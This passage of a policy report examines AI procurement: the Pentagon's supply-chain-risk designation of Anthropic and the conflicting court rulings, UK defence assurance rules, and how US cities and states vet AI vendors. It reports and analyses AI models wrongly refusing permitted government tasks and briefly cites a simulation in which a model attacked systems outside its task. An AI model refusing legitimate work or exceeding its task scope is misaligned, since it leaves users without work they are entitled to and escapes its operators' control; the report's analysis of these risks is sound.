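Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it, such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A cloud provider with a single Pentagon contract, for example, would have had to stop renting computers to Anthropic, even for civilian work. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order this wider boycott.

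Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," although he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat on 2 March. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products.

### Why two courts reached different results

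The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on defence systems through the global technology supply chain. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but Congress defined the term differently in each.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
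| Who may create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a covered product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September |

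Lin ruled that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that a vendor does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term.

Lin also found little evidence of a technical threat. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access or alter a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. She answered that many technology vendors could do the same with an update, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before using it.

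The Pentagon had also skipped some required steps. Its own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but did not discuss any he had considered.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. She had taken the same view in her preliminary injunction of 26 March, which Michael called "a disgrace". She wrote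 then that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

#### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit, which hears FASCSA cases, rejected Anthropic's reading of the word "manipulate" in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the word required bad intent because it appeared alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed, partly because Congress had used "manipulate" twice in the definition and the word does not always imply bad intent, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority's test was what a supplier did to the product's function, regardless of its reasons.

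Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). He did not reject Lin's reading of Section 3252. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority found no requirement of bad motive in FASCSA. The two rulings are therefore compatible on the statutes.

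They do conflict over free speech. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and saw no causal link to the company's advocacy. Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, but Hegseth threatened it only after the contract talks stalled. In April, when the same three judges refused to suspend the designation, they called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

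The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for about two years without calling them a security risk. Anthropic's refusal to drop them probably started the dispute, but anger at the company's public statements helps to explain why the government went so far. For example, the government stopped the Treasury from using Claude, which would have been unnecessary if it only wanted different terms.

The majority also rejected the complaint about unfair procedure. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision, and it accepted the need for urgency because the Iran war began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

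Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe reports that she thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as Section 3252 and would have found the exclusion unlawful. On her reading, the Pentagon could not use the statute against a vendor that enforced openly stated limits in good faith.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Varona (2026) reported in Law360, a legal news service, that Anthropic argued the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, says such requests rarely succeed but thinks this one has a better chance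 because of the dissent and the conflict with the California court.

### When a refusal counts as a fault

The majority treated Claude's refusals as a reliability problem. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and Katsas reasoned that this training manipulates how the product works. According to RedState, he called this a "certainty" rather than a mere risk. He worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

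The known incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation overseas while talking to a software supplier. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to Steptoe's account of the ruling, Anthropic asserted that an operation would break its terms of use. In the California case, however, nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Neither incident involved Claude Gov refusing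 an order during an operation.

The majority's reasoning also combines contract limits and trained refusals, which work differently. The two disputed limits were promises by the customer, and the model would not necessarily have refused if the Pentagon had broken them. Refusals come from training, so the Pentagon could have won the right to all lawful uses and still received a model that refused some lawful requests. Lin read the government's filings as a concession that accepting the contract terms would not have been enough for Anthropic to avoid the designation.

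This matters to other vendors because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. If that training counts as manipulation, the statute could cover many of the models the Pentagon buys, and officials would have wide discretion over which vendors to exclude. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use FASCSA against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

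A vendor could therefore lose its military customers because its model refused a request, even if a red-teamer would count that refusal as a success for the model. Such a refusal could also have breached a contract under GSA's March draft. A buyer could avoid some of this confusion by stating in the solicitation which tasks the model must perform and how often it may wrongly refuse them.

### The commander's case and the vendor's case

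A commander has good reason to worry about even rare refusals. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 100, and an operation needs 200 requests. If refusals were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Staff could often rephrase a refused request, but in some operations they would not have time.

Testing beforehand reduces this risk but can't remove it. Testers who see no refusals in 300 realistic prompts can be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below 1%. They would need about 30,000 prompts without a refusal to be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000. Refusals also tend to cluster on certain subjects. Testers who know the mission can look for them there, but an unexpected mission may raise a subject that nobody tested.

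Contractual limits create a different problem, because a commander may have to stop and ask whether an action is allowed. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, the arrangement would not work in an attack that left only minutes to respond.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case. AFPI senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The majority took a similar view and left it to the President and the Secretary of War, who, unlike Anthropic, are accountable to voters, to balance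 these risks.

This is a strong argument for buying from someone else but a weaker one for the designation, which also stopped other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The Pentagon answered that its ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin thought existing rules could, but the Pentagon's point has some force because the rule she quoted as an example exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude.

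Anthropic's best argument is that a safeguard is worth little if a powerful customer can force the company to abandon it. In October, 17 former senior national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, made this case to the full appeals court. According to MeriTalk, they wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also argued that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before completing the formal determination and found his reasons afterwards.

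A vendor also knows things about its model that the buyer may not. If Anthropic is right that Claude can't safely run an autonomous weapon, soldiers and civilians are better off when the company says so. Another vendor that saw Anthropic excluded may leave such warnings out of its own negotiations. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could discourage "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology.

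This argument is stronger for the limit on autonomous weapons than for the one on surveillance. Anthropic has technical evidence about Claude's reliability, whereas the proper extent of domestic surveillance is mostly a question for Congress and the courts. The company can still refuse to take part in surveillance, as any business can, but it has no special expertise on that question that the Pentagon should defer to.

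### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Hegseth had required an "any lawful use" provision in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted this term, which xAI had accepted and Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and the Pentagon also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer".

Lin's order does not say what this layer does and mentions it only through Amodei's criticism. In an internal memo that later leaked to The Information, a technology news site, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues. He was writing about a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, and he did not know the Pentagon would read the memo in court.

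If the layer can block requests, the Pentagon accepted a safeguard that could interfere with an operation more directly than Anthropic's two contract clauses could. On the appeals court's reasoning, the layer would also be a clearer case of manipulating the product. Its acceptance would suggest that officials would tolerate some technical safeguards, but not a vendor's right to rule out a lawful use.

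Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene or show Anthropic the scores. If OpenAI's layer works the same way, it would have no effect on what the military can do.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, which stood to benefit from Anthropic's exclusion, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

### What exclusion cost Anthropic

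The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. Even the full $100 million a year was at most about a third of 1% of the company's annualised revenue, which it put at more than $30 billion in April 2026.

The supply-chain designation threatened much more because it affected other customers. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

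Anthropic produced these estimates for a lawsuit in which a large loss helped its case, but Lin noted that the government had submitted nothing to rebut them. MeriTalk reported that in April the appeals judges, who seemed less persuaded, weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war.

Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, then rose to more than $47 billion in May. Monthly revenue therefore went from about $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion. The government cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the designation had not damaged the company's reputation.

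Lin gave this evidence little weight. Her injunction had suspended the government-wide ban, the boycott and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, so both run-rate figures come from a period when most of the threatened measures were not in force. The FASCSA designation remained in effect. From April, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but other agencies could buy from it. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic could grow quickly without the Pentagon's business, but they can't show how it would have done under a ban covering every agency and defence contractor.

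Growth also has to be compared with what Anthropic would have achieved if Hegseth had never designated it. Suppose its run rate would have reached $50 billion in May. The designation would then have been costing it $3 billion a year in business, even though its actual run rate had risen by 57% in a month. Nobody can observe what the run rate would have been. Some losses would also have taken longer to appear, because the Pentagon had allowed 180 days to remove Claude and contractors needed time to test replacements.

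Reuters reported that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions of dollars and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing. This claim goes further than Anthropic's forecast to Lin, and Reuters gave no breakdown of the figure.

The exclusion was also incomplete. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, by April. Steptoe found in October that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clauses may still have to find where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to.

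If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least ten times the value of the contract. In the deterrence condition, a 10% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, about six times the $33 million cost of the fix in the earlier example. A supply-chain designation could therefore push even a very large vendor to repair a dangerous fault, but the Pentagon used it against Anthropic, which would not drop two usage limits.

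## British defence: assurance rules and the expertise to apply them

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon treated the resulting limit as an obstacle. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has rules that call for this kind of information about reliability. Its projects must show that an AI system is dependable, and officials must sometimes stop using one that isn't. But the rules can deter a vendor only if someone at the ministry can tell good evidence from bad, and recent studies suggest that its buying teams often lack the expertise to do so.

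### What a project has to show

The rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. They cover AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need, from target recognition to language models for human resources. They leave out common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if the risk is low.

| Stage | What JSP 936 requires |
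|---|---|
| Start of the project | An ethical risk assessment and legal advice |
| Setting requirements | A hazard analysis, and performance targets for the conditions of use |
| Contracting | Proof of the supplier's competence, and documented sources for training and test data |
| Testing | Results from across the conditions of use, including edge cases, and proof of safe behaviour outside them |
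| After an update | Tests of both existing and new behaviour |
| In use | Monitoring, and withdrawal if the system goes outside acceptable bounds |

Suppose the army wants an assistant, built on an American language model, to plan fuel deliveries. The team must first define the conditions in which the assistant should work, which the ministry calls its "operational design domain". Good results on deliveries between British bases would be weak evidence that the assistant would work on a battlefield, where an enemy can feed it false reports. If the team meant to use it there, it would have to test it for those conditions too.

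The ministry wants as much confidence in a purchased system as in one it built itself. That is demanding for a frontier developer, which would have to document the origin and legality of all its model's training data. Pentagon officials reportedly found Grok's training data hard to trace, and other developers may struggle to do better. A team that can't get the evidence may "tailor" the rules to its project, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. The ministry also calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A supplier with gaps in its evidence might therefore lose the sale, or a team might buy the system despite the gaps.

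JSP 936 also requires models to come with information about their known errors and weaknesses. This gives a British official firmer grounds to demand an unflattering red-team report than GSA's March draft gave an American official. But the ministry declined to set a scale of dependability. It left the officials who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate, so British vendors, like American ones, can't look up what score would lose them a sale.

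### Who may accept the risk

A project team rates each use of AI from minor to critical, based on how likely and how bad the harm would be. The ministry's main branches, such as the army, can approve minor and moderate risks themselves. Major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

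The rating assumes that the safeguards work as intended. Suppose that without a filter, attackers can make the fuel assistant leak its plans in 30% of attempts, and the vendor claims that its filter stops 95% of those leaks. Only 1.5% of attempts would then succeed, and the army might approve the risk itself. If the filter stops only 70%, the rate is 9%, and the decision might belong to someone more senior. An official who can't check the vendor's claim may send the decision to the wrong person.

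Each component organisation of the UK Ministry of Defence has also nominated a responsible AI senior officer, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). If an AI system comes from abroad, as most frontier models do, this officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

British defence officials have less freedom than American officials to ignore a serious failure. GSA's October clause allows an agency to suspend a model, whereas JSP 936 requires officials to halt development or deployment if severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present. They must also withdraw a working system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level reviews it, and they must not adopt AI where the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk. Vendors should take these duties seriously, though each one depends on an official deciding what is unacceptable.

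### What the government-wide note adds

The UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement policy note for central departments and their agencies, does little to fill the gaps. It offers three example tender questions, two on whether the bidder used AI to write its bid and one on whether the product or service uses AI. Under the note, officials should not score the answers. They may add scored questions of their own, which could cover red-teaming, but the note contains no request for suppliers' test results.

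In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells commented on an earlier version of PPN 017 that contained the same policy. The crucial risk behind the policy, he wrote, seemed to be language models' false statements. According to the UK Government's summary, *PPN 017 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement*, the note also excludes "special regime contracts", so many defence purchases may fall outside it.

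### Whether buying teams can judge the evidence

In January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee published the results of an inquiry into the ministry's AI expertise. It found that AI specialists had limited influence on decisions about what to buy and that the ministry was short of AI staff, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). The committee heard from witnesses, including defence technology companies, but did not survey a sample of buying teams, so its findings are good evidence that these problems existed but don't show how many teams had them.

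Di Cooke's brief for CSIS, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from policy documents and earlier research, and reports no interviews or surveys. Cooke argues that the ministry has never given its procurement staff the resources to judge whether a model is reliable and secure. It has started to train them. Commercial X, a specialist buying unit, helped develop a course called "How to buy AI", and the first recruits to its programme for buyers of experimental technology joined in March 2025. Cooke thinks these efforts are too small for the number of AI purchases ahead.

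The most direct evidence comes from *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. It draws on published guidance and interviews with 15 people from government and industry between August and October 2025. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence tests technology generally, but called its work on AI assurance "nascent". Procurement specialists and senior decision-makers may not know what evidence they can ask a supplier to produce. Some people also assume that every system the government buys has already been through assurance, which could help a vendor hide a bad result.

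Fifteen interviews are not many for a study that also covers the police and the intelligence agencies. Some of the interviewees sold assurance services, so they stood to gain if the government decided it needed outside help. But the ministry had made a similar admission in JSP 936, saying it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in 2026 and listed the adequacy of evidence and argument among eight areas of difficulty.

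The intelligence agencies seem further ahead. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees thought that national security organisations generally did AI assurance well. They had adopted AI early, when there were few outside testers to hire, so they built their own teams. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has a tool for managing models in which each model card goes through a technical review and then a policy review. The British government can evidently develop this expertise, although the ministry is much larger and would need it in many more places.

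Other militaries report similar difficulties. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on public documents, a closed workshop, and interviews with selected procurement officials and other experts. Goussac and Boulanin found that some militaries lacked skilled workers and that hype could obscure what AI products can do. They argue that buyers need independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. The Pentagon reduced its own capacity to do this when it cut its operational test office in half. The SIPRI study doesn't count how many militaries have these problems, so it can't show whether Britain is better or worse than most.

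### Why a UK AISI test is not a certificate

UK AISI has some of the government's best testers, but JSP 936 gives it no part in accepting risk, even when a team has no experts of its own. Karner and colleagues found that no independent body has the standing to inspect and approve AI for defence and security.

Even a body with that standing could not approve the army's fuel assistant by testing only the model it runs on. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that confidence in a system requires a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. Suppose the claim is that the assistant will not attack systems outside its task. The rate at which Astra made such attacks in UK AISI's simulation is relevant evidence, but OpenAI's cyber filters were off during the simulation. The army would have to work out how those filters, the assistant's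 tools and the planning task would change the rate. JSP 936 requires this work whenever the tests took place in a different environment from the one where the system will be used.

The army would need the same kind of argument if the result were good, because a model that never attacked the wrong target in a cyber simulation might still accept a false report about a fuel depot. A buyer can best use a UK AISI result to decide what to ask for next, such as the same test on the finished product with its filters on.

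Buyers also need to know how testers produced a score. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in civil public services, shows that a system's reported accuracy rises when testers leave out disputed questions. It also finds that British and EU requirements call for testing but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. A buyer who doesn't know to ask whether questions were left out could choose the worse of two products because its score is higher.

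The ministry's own AI Model Arena, where suppliers compete on defence tasks in realistic missions and under attack, comes closer to what its buyers need. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. CSIS notes that the Arena still lacks permanent status and a defined way to use its results in monitoring after purchase. Karner and colleagues say this kind of competition is poorly suited to AI built into a larger platform, such as a vehicle.

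### Fast and urgent purchases

Since April 2026, the ministry has had a three-month procurement track for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. According to CSIS, it previously took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million, although that figure presumably includes a lot of complex hardware.

Faster buying can improve test evidence by keeping it current. According to Goussac and Boulanin, Palantir and the defence technology company Anduril told the Defence Committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. After a six-year purchase, the test results would describe an obsolete model. A three-month purchase leaves enough time to run an existing benchmark, but very little to recruit testers, define the conditions of use and build a realistic test from scratch. A team without its own experts will probably accept the vendor's results.

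A direct award, which gives a supplier the contract without a competition, removes another check. Officials don't have to compare rival products, so they may not notice that one is much easier to hijack than the others. The supplier also has less reason to fear a bad result if it knows the ministry isn't considering anyone else.

The ministry has a separate process for urgent capability requirements, which are needs that can't wait for a normal purchase. In May 2024, its ethics advisers discussed how AI might require changes to that process (UK Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024). JSP 936 contains no shorter set of tests for urgent cases. It allows trade-offs between ethical risk and military need if the responsible AI officer ensures that the risks are identified and managed.

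Buying an imperfect system quickly can be the right decision. Troops under drone attack may be safer with a detector that misses one drone in ten than with no detector for a year. The ministry would then need to run the remaining tests after delivery. JSP 936 requires it to monitor performance, but CSIS found that this duty had not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. The supplier may therefore not have agreed to help with the later tests.

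### Evidence in an actual purchase

Neither CSIS nor Karner and colleagues name a British defence purchase in which assurance evidence changed or delayed the decision, or in which officials saw bad evidence and bought anyway. Such cases may exist unreported, since the ministry keeps much of its buying secret. A supplier that lost a contract over a test result would probably know why, but the loss could deter its competitors only if they heard about it, and they might not.

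The closest British example in Karner and colleagues' study is the police, who outsourced independent tests of live facial recognition's accuracy and bias to the National Physical Laboratory before introducing the technology more widely. The laboratory brought in a private company to help. A public body can therefore hire expertise it lacks. Karner and colleagues do not report whether the results affected which system the police chose or how they used it.

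## States, cities, universities and hospitals: how smaller buyers vet AI

British police could hire a national laboratory to test facial recognition before using it more widely. A city of 150,000 people that wants a chatbot to answer questions about building permits probably can't afford that, and is unlikely to employ anyone who could red-team the chatbot. It has to rely on evidence from others, such as the vendor's answers to a questionnaire, the developer's model card, a security certificate or a contract that a larger government has already negotiated.

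There are enough small buyers to put real pressure on vendors if they act together. But they can act on a bad result only if someone looks for one, and a lot of AI enters city government without that review.

### How AI reaches a city without a review

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop their own AI. Even when a city ran a full competition, it often couldn't use the product until it had signed a contract, and some employees regretted terms they had accepted before problems appeared.

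Many AI tools never go through competitive bidding. City staff can usually make small purchases on a government card without involving the procurement department, because cheap purchases are assumed to carry little risk. But AI tools can still be risky when they cost little or nothing. ChatGPT can be free, and one city's generative AI pilot cost $5. An IT leader said his city had little oversight of such purchases and might not know about them. Gifts, such as the predictive policing technology Palantir donated to New Orleans, can also escape review.

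A city can also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating the terms. Or a vendor may add AI to software the city already uses. Several city employees struggled to switch off new AI features in office software their cities depended on.

Even when the IT department reviews a tool, it mostly checks security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers of ordinary software tend to assume that it does what it was programmed to do, so they may never ask how often an AI tool is wrong. One employee told Johnson and colleagues that the team buying a chatbot had not discussed the risk of false answers with the vendor.

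The study concludes that governments acquire most AI through these side routes. The interviews are good evidence that the routes exist and weaken review, but "most" is less certain because nobody counted purchases. The sample, recruited through professional contacts, leans towards large cities, and small towns may review AI even less.

State governments can also lose track of their AI, and officials who don't know they have a system won't look for its test results. According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), California officials found six high-risk, AI-like systems in use a year after reporting none.

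State contracts often give officials little help after the purchase. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and classed 77% of their provisions as standard boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. One strong clause on testing could matter more than 50 weak ones, so these counts can mislead. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an official who leaves out such a clause may have to wait years to add it.

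### What vendors write about themselves

Many local governments now use the same questionnaire, the "AI FactSheet". The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote its 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used it. The coalition publishes the completed forms in a searchable registry, but it mainly checks that no answers are missing and leaves each government to judge them.

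Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 forms vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation scored the answers separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. They used a published scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, on which 1 means the vendor disclosed little or nothing relevant and 3 means it gave a substantive answer. They also read all the answers for recurring patterns, and the team interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

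Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. They did much worse on the questions a safety-minded buyer would care about. For training data and evaluation, 22 forms each got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images". Some vendors left fields blank or supplied broken links.

Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Other vendors reported business benefits instead, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report, which does not measure the quality of the reports.

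Even a reported accuracy figure may not help a buyer much. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If its product got 18 of 20 test questions right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, compared with about 89% to 91% if it got 1,800 of 2,000 right. The city would also need to know where the questions came from, since a chatbot can do well on simple questions about opening hours and badly on zoning. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so buyers couldn't use the forms to compare rival products.

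Kuehnert and colleagues did not score resistance to jailbreaks separately, but a vendor that won't disclose an accuracy figure is unlikely to volunteer the share of jailbreak attempts that worked.

#### Why the forms say so little

Most of the vendors interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, but they also had reasons to keep their own answers vague. They expected anything they sent to a government to become public and be available to competitors. Small companies saw the registry as free advertising, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form.

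Other vendors couldn't answer because they hadn't trained the models they used. A company that builds a permit chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, doesn't know exactly what data OpenAI used to train the model. The company could pass on OpenAI's model card, but the city would still need a test of the finished chatbot.

Agencies often make do with security certificates, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO certifications. Like FedRAMP authorization, these are poor evidence of how a model behaves. The agencies had no comparable certificate for bias or for a model's fitness for a particular job.

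One privacy specialist got better answers by telling a vendor to "do the best you can". The vendor then knew the questions weren't a trap, so it gave an imperfect but honest reply. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the form to start a conversation and relying on audits, trials or tests for the final judgment.

The procurement argument relies on vendors fearing the effect of a bad result, but if the buyer depends on the vendor to report that result, the same fear gives the vendor a reason to hide it. A city could reduce this problem by treating a missing answer as worse than a mediocre one. It could discuss a disclosed weakness with the vendor but reject a bid that left the performance section blank.

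The 39 forms are a small share of those in use. The researchers volunteered with the coalition while they studied it, and three of them had also worked on the study of city purchasing, so the two studies are not fully independent. The researchers scored how much vendors disclosed without checking whether it was true, and a vendor that submitted a short form could still have an excellent product.

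### What buyers did with bad news

City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they cared about privacy, bias and accuracy, but the employees' accounts of particular purchases are better evidence of whether those concerns affected vendors.

| What the city learned | What it did |
|---|---|
| A vendor called basic performance data "proprietary" | Refused to buy |
| Zoom had an AI notetaker that made staff uncomfortable | Stopped paying for Zoom |
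| A vendor disclosed where its autonomous drones were less accurate | Restricted where staff could use them |
| A gunshot-detection vendor supplied no evaluations after the sale | Developed its own measures |

Only the drone vendor had disclosed a technical weakness, and the city responded by changing how it used the drones. That was probably better for safety than refusing to buy them, because the city learned where the drones would work badly and didn't punish the vendor for saying so. But the vendor had little reason to fix the drones if it could make the sale anyway.

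The city that refused to buy did so because it had no test result. Its rules required AI purchases to pass a review, and its IT director believed she had the authority to say no. In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not stop it, and many sales went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A city can therefore make refusals more likely by giving its reviewers a veto, even if it can't afford better tests.

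Employees also sometimes struggled to interpret the evidence they did get. One privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of performance but didn't know what value would be good enough. Price was easier to judge, and four of the 19 interviewees described turning down AI because it cost too much.

Neither study covers universities, hospitals or banks, and cities may be a poor guide to how they vet AI. A large bank may have its own staff to test models, while a small college may have less help than a city. A hospital also has more to lose from a wrong answer about a drug dose than a permit office does from one about a fence. These differences could make some institutions much stricter buyers, but a strict policy isn't evidence that a vendor lost a sale.

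Anthropic lost a sale when a business partner dropped Claude from its Food and Drug Administration work, but the partner was responding to the government's action against Anthropic, not to a bad safety result.

### California's rules for AI vendors

California asks vendors more about AI before signing a contract than most cities do. The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) requires bidders to tell the state if they plan to supply generative AI or use it in work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the contract's performance. The agency's chief information officer must then assess the risk. The state can disqualify a bidder that hides its use of AI and reject a bid that presents "an unacceptable level of risk".

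These rules give officials clear authority to refuse a dangerous product, though the department's summary doesn't define an unacceptable risk or require red-team results. The state had not yet added the language to its standard terms for universities but planned to do so soon. To reassure vendors about disclosure, officials told a vendor forum that they would not use a new generative AI form to disqualify anyone, Industry Insider — California reported. That may have encouraged honest answers, but vendors also learned that an unflattering answer would not by itself lose them the sale.

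#### The March 2026 order

On 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools" governments have to shape markets. He gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell to the state. In these, vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against three kinds of harm:

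- illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent;
- harmful bias in models, or a lack of governance to reduce it;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, such as unlawful surveillance or discrimination.

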